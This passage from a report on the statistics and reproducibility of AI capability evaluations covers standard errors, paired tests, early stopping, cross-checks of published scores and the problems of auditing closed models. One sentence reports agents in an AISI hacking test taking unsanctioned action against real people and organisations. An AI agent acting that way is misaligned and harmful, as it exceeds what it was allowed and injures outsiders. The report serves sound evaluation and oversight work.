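*B* is the variance of the true success rates between tasks. *W* is the variation between attempts at the same task, the average of *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*). For pass-or-fail tasks, *B* + *W* = *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the overall score, so with one attempt per task this formula reduces to the one in the first section. A score of 80% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/198), or 2.8 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, or ±5.6 points.

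That interval describes how well the model would do on other questions of the same kind. A second evaluator who uses the same 198 questions should see much less variation, because the *B*/*n* term drops out. The next table uses an assumed *W* of 0.04, a quarter of the total variance.

| Questions | Attempts per question | Standard error for similar questions | Standard error for the same questions |
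|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | 1 | 2.8 points | 1.4 points |
| 198 | 4 | 2.6 points | 0.7 points |
| 198 | 16 | 2.5 points | 0.4 points |
| 792 | 1 | 1.4 points | 0.7 points |

More attempts at the same questions make a rerun on those questions more precise, but they barely improve the estimate for similar questions. The second and fourth rows both use 792 attempts, but only the fourth halves the error for similar questions. If a benchmark has only one long task, the result applies to that task alone, however many attempts the evaluator makes.

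The standard error of the difference between two runs is √2 times that of each run. For two single-attempt runs on the same 198 questions, this standard error is 2.0 points. A 5-point gap would therefore be unlikely by chance, even though each score lies inside the other's ±5.6-point interval. An evaluator needs at least two attempts per question to estimate *W*, which is another argument for the Princeton proposal.

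NIST's statistical report AI 800-3 uses generalized linear mixed models, a form of regression that can give each question its own difficulty, to estimate accuracy on questions similar to those in a benchmark. The report applies this method to 22 AI models on three benchmarks and finds that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The method also shows how much of the variation comes from each source.

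Both formulas assume that the tasks are independent. Team B's 200 tasks come from only 40 programs, and a model that understands a program will probably do well on all five of its bugs. If the results of tasks from the same program have a correlation of *r*, groups of *m* tasks multiply the variance by

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

With *m* = 5 and *r* = 0.3, the variance is 2.2 times as large. If *W* is 0.08, team B's standard error for similar bugs rises from 2.8 to 4.1 points. Adding bugs from the same 40 programs would reduce this error less than adding new programs. The standard error for a repeat on the same tasks is still 0.9 points.

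### Comparing two runs

ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. If another model scores 87, the intervals overlap and, according to ISED, there may be no statistical reason to think it is better. But overlap is a poor test when both models have answered the same questions. A paired comparison is better because it removes the variation that comes from some questions being easy for both models and others being hard for both.

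In an invented example, two runs cover the same 200 tasks with one attempt each. The first solves 120 (60%) and the second 134 (67%). Both solve 112, so 8 tasks succeed only in the first run and 22 only in the second. As separate samples, the scores differ by 7 points with a standard error of 4.8, which could easily be chance. With *b* and *c* as the numbers of tasks that only one run solved, the paired standard error is

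(1/*n*) √( *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)<sup>2</sup>/*n* ),

or 2.7 points, so the gap is 2.6 standard errors. An exact test gives the same answer. If each of the 30 disagreements were equally likely to favour either run, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would occur only 1.6% of the time. This comparison requires results for each task, so it is impossible if the first evaluator published only the total.

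With few attempts, even a large difference can be uninformative. On The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, AISI reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would divide the nine successes at least this unevenly. Of the 167,960 ways to choose which 9 of the 20 attempts succeed, 62,120 give a split at least as uneven as 3 to 6 in either direction, so the p-value is about 0.37.

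The models may still differ in ability, because with ten attempts each, GPT-5.5's success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65% and Mythos Preview's from 26% to 88%. If the observed rates stayed at 30% and 60%, the p-value would be about 0.11 with 20 attempts per model and 0.04 with 30. Comparing the average number of steps completed, which AISI also plots, could reveal a difference with fewer attempts because it counts progress made in failed attempts.

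### When to stop sampling

An evaluator can also decide the number of attempts during the run. Optstop, an open-source AISI tool that works with Inspect, keeps sampling where the results are still uncertain and stops elsewhere. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the method. As results arrive, the tool calculates a 97% credible interval for the success rate on each task and each group of tasks, such as one model's attempts at one benchmark. Under the tool's statistical model, the true success rate has a 97% probability of being within that interval.

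Sampling stops when the interval is narrower than a width δ set by the evaluator or has almost stopped shrinking. Otherwise, the group runs to its full planned size. A δ of 0.05 means a precision of ±2.5 percentage points. The tasks must be in random order, because otherwise an easy first half could end the run too early.

Stopping early is risky when successes are rare, since a single success may be what the evaluator is looking for. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with δ. When there are no successes, the width shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, so sampling takes about five times as many attempts to stop.

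Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, which combined three types of score with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 tasks and ten attempts per task. All the attempts ran to the end, while optstop recorded when it would have stopped. Stopping early would have saved 57% to 97% of the attempts overall, and 59% to 84% on pass-or-fail tasks. It would have changed the scores by 0.6 points on average and by 2.2 at most.

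These savings are relative to a plan with many attempts, and AISI's *Optimal stopping* acknowledges that an evaluation with fewer planned attempts may save less. The nine settings used question-answering and writing benchmarks, not long agent tasks. The lowest success rate was about 5%, so the safeguard for rare successes never took effect in any of them, though Pilditch tested it separately.

A run can also stop without producing a precise score. Under the assumption used earlier, with 198 questions and a score of 80%, extra attempts cannot reduce the standard error for similar questions below about 2.5 points, so the 97% interval stays more than 10 points wide. If δ is 0.05, only the second rule could then end sampling for the group. Optstop records the reason for every decision, and a second evaluator needs that record and the thresholds. A cautious evaluator can first apply Optstop to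 a finished run and check that the shortened run gives the same score.

In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues propose sequential tests whose stopping rules depend on the evaluation's purpose, since ranking models and checking one during development require different amounts of data.

### Epoch AI's check of developers' scores

Epoch AI compared its own GPQA-Diamond scores with published ones for eight models, each from a different developer. Seven of the published scores came from the developers. Mistral had not reported a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's result that Mistral had endorsed.

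| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 points |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 points |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 points |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 points |
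| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 points |

Epoch AI divided each difference by its standard error. No difference exceeded one standard error, and the p-values ranged from 0.32 to 0.95. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare, and found no evidence that developers had inflated their scores by taking a majority vote over many answers.

The test is more lenient than it looks. Epoch AI usually makes 16 runs on this benchmark, in which case variation between attempts would add at most 0.9 points to its standard error. Most of the 2.0 to 3.2 points must then come from the choice of questions, which was the same for both sides. The test also leaves out the sampling error in the published score, which makes it stricter. If a quarter of the variance comes from attempts and each published score is a single run, the largest difference, for Llama 4 Maverick, rises from 1.0 to about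 1.6 standard errors, which is still compatible with chance.

Testing each model separately could miss a small bias that all developers share. Six of the seven scores reported by developers were higher than Epoch AI's, and the developers' scores averaged 1.1 points higher across all seven. If a developer's score were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch AI's, a split at least this uneven would happen 12.5% of the time, so the table is only weak evidence of a bias.

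The check covers one benchmark and, for each developer, only the best model Epoch AI had run. It therefore leaves out the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose scores didn't match in the first section. Anthropic claimed 65% for that model, and Epoch AI measured 55% with a standard error of 3 points. Like CAISI's use of the same benchmark, Epoch AI's check provides little evidence about agent tasks.

### METR's change of tasks and software

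In January 2026, METR replaced its time-horizon estimates with a new version, Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, so the suite grew from 170 tasks to 228. At the same time, it moved from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect. Any change in a model's horizon could therefore come from the tasks, the software or chance.

To separate these, METR ran some models on both sets of tasks with both kinds of software. The table shows the estimated 50% horizons in minutes.

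| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

For o3, the new tasks explain the increase. Switching to Inspect lowered o3's horizon by 17% on the old tasks and barely changed it on the new ones. METR also compared five models task by task on the old suite, and two, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with Vivaria, probably because its scaffold and prompts suited them slightly better. METR concludes that the software accounts for a relatively small share of the overall change.

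METR also reports that the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals, but points out that this is weak reassurance. The intervals come from bootstrapping, which recalculates the estimate many times from random resamples of the data, here of task families, tasks and attempts. They show how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, but the two suites share most of their tasks. The paired test is better for comparing software on identical tasks.

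Adding tasks reduced the uncertainty, which extra attempts could not do. As the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon. However, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

The revision also shortened the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two early GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the original and revised evaluations measure slightly different things.

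METR produced new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and some had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. The doubling time since 2019, about 196 days, still relies on the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR tested two models on the new tasks with the old software before their developer withdrew them. An evaluator planning such a change should run both setups side by side while the old models are still available.

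### Why audits of closed models are hard to repeat

A model can also change before outsiders see it. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview before its release and later received a newer checkpoint, which it says had stronger hacking results. Besides its six successes on The Last Ones, the newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower, a second simulated attack that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concludes that its estimates can change noticeably between versions of the same model, even without a new release.

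One confirmed success is enough to show that the newer checkpoint can complete Cooling Tower, but how much the success rate rose is less certain. Even if the older checkpoint had failed ten times out of ten, Fisher's test would give a p-value of 0.21. Anyone who repeats the test also has to know which checkpoint they have, since "Claude Mythos Preview" refers to both.

The audited model and the public one may also have different safeguards. NIST says developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and its agreements also allow tests in classified settings. Suppose a model succeeds in 70% of attempts without safeguards, and the public version refuses 30% of attempts at random. An outsider testing the public version would measure 49% and might wrongly conclude that the audit had overstated the model's ability.

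The tasks may also be secret. ISED advises evaluators to withhold dangerous material, attack methods and a large part of any test set that developers could train on.

The cheapest remedy is to share the full logs with a few trusted institutions. ISED specifies separately what evaluators should give to the public, to trusted bodies and to developers. A trusted institution can regrade the answers, look for errors and recalculate the score at smaller budgets, but it can't tell from the logs whether the model would succeed again. Logs of a successful attack are also dangerous if they leak, so they need secure storage.

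Another option is to bring the model to the secret tasks. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a service in which organisations submit either datasets or models, and NIST runs the tests without letting the data be used to train any model. The service starts with models that process images and text, on tasks from quantum science, genomics and public safety. Re-running a test through this service would keep the questions hidden from the developer, but the developer would have to submit the same checkpoint. Collecting many secret datasets in one place also makes a breach more damaging. CAISI is looking for technical alternatives. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that it has teamed up with the nonprofit OpenMined on methods that keep data confidential during an evaluation.

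Keeping the audited checkpoint would allow a true repeat. Storage is cheap, but running the model again ties up expensive servers and staff. Security is the larger problem, because the archive would hold capable models that may have no safeguards. These models could be stolen, and they could also cause harm while being tested. In 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own hacking tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and it later changed the security of its evaluations. Every additional site that runs such a model needs equally strong containment.

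For the most dangerous capabilities, having two institutions test the same checkpoint before release, each with its own scaffold, may be safer than keeping the model available for years. This roughly doubles the cost of testing and takes up scarce time before launch. To help outsiders, the auditor can also run a small set of public tasks on both the audited checkpoint and the released version with its safeguards on. The difference in results would show roughly how far the released version is from the audited checkpoint.

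### When two results disagree

Suppose team C repeats team B's evaluation and succeeds in 610 of 1,000 attempts, or 61.0%, compared with team B's 68.4%. It makes sense to start with explanations that can be checked in the logs, since new runs cost money and questions about the checkpoint may need the provider's help. But if identity probes flagged a problem during either run, the checkpoint and serving setup should be checked first.

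1. Chance. Team C compares the success rates task by task. The average difference is 7.4 points with a standard error of 2.1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With a difference of less than two standard errors, it could stop here or make more attempts if the decision depends on a smaller gap.
2. Errors and timeouts. The logs show that 30 of team C's attempts ended in server errors and counted as failures. Team C runs them again under team B's rule and 19 succeed, which reduces the gap to 5.5 points.
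3. Budget. Both teams counted cached input, and about 4% of attempts hit the token limit in each run. If one team had used a higher limit, it could rescore its own logs at the lower one.
4. Attempt rules. Both teams allowed one submission without feedback. They also need the same rule for cheating, such as finding the answer online instead of working it out. NIST recommends checking transcripts for cheating and standardising what agents may do.
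5. Scaffold. Team C used a newer version that summarises the history after 60,000 tokens instead of 130,000. It repeats all the tasks with the recorded version and succeeds in 676 attempts. The remaining gap is 0.8 points with a standard error of 1.3, so team C can stop. If the gap had remained, the memory limits of the test machine would be the next thing to compare.
6. Serving. The evaluator runs a sample of the same tasks through another host or the developer's API, with everything else unchanged. Replies that all end at the same length, garbled tool calls or an ignored effort setting would point to the host.
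7. Checkpoint. The evaluator compares checksums if the weights are public, or new probe replies with the archived ones if they are not, and asks the provider what changed. If the old checkpoint is gone, the two scores belong to different models, and the second neither confirms nor refutes the first.
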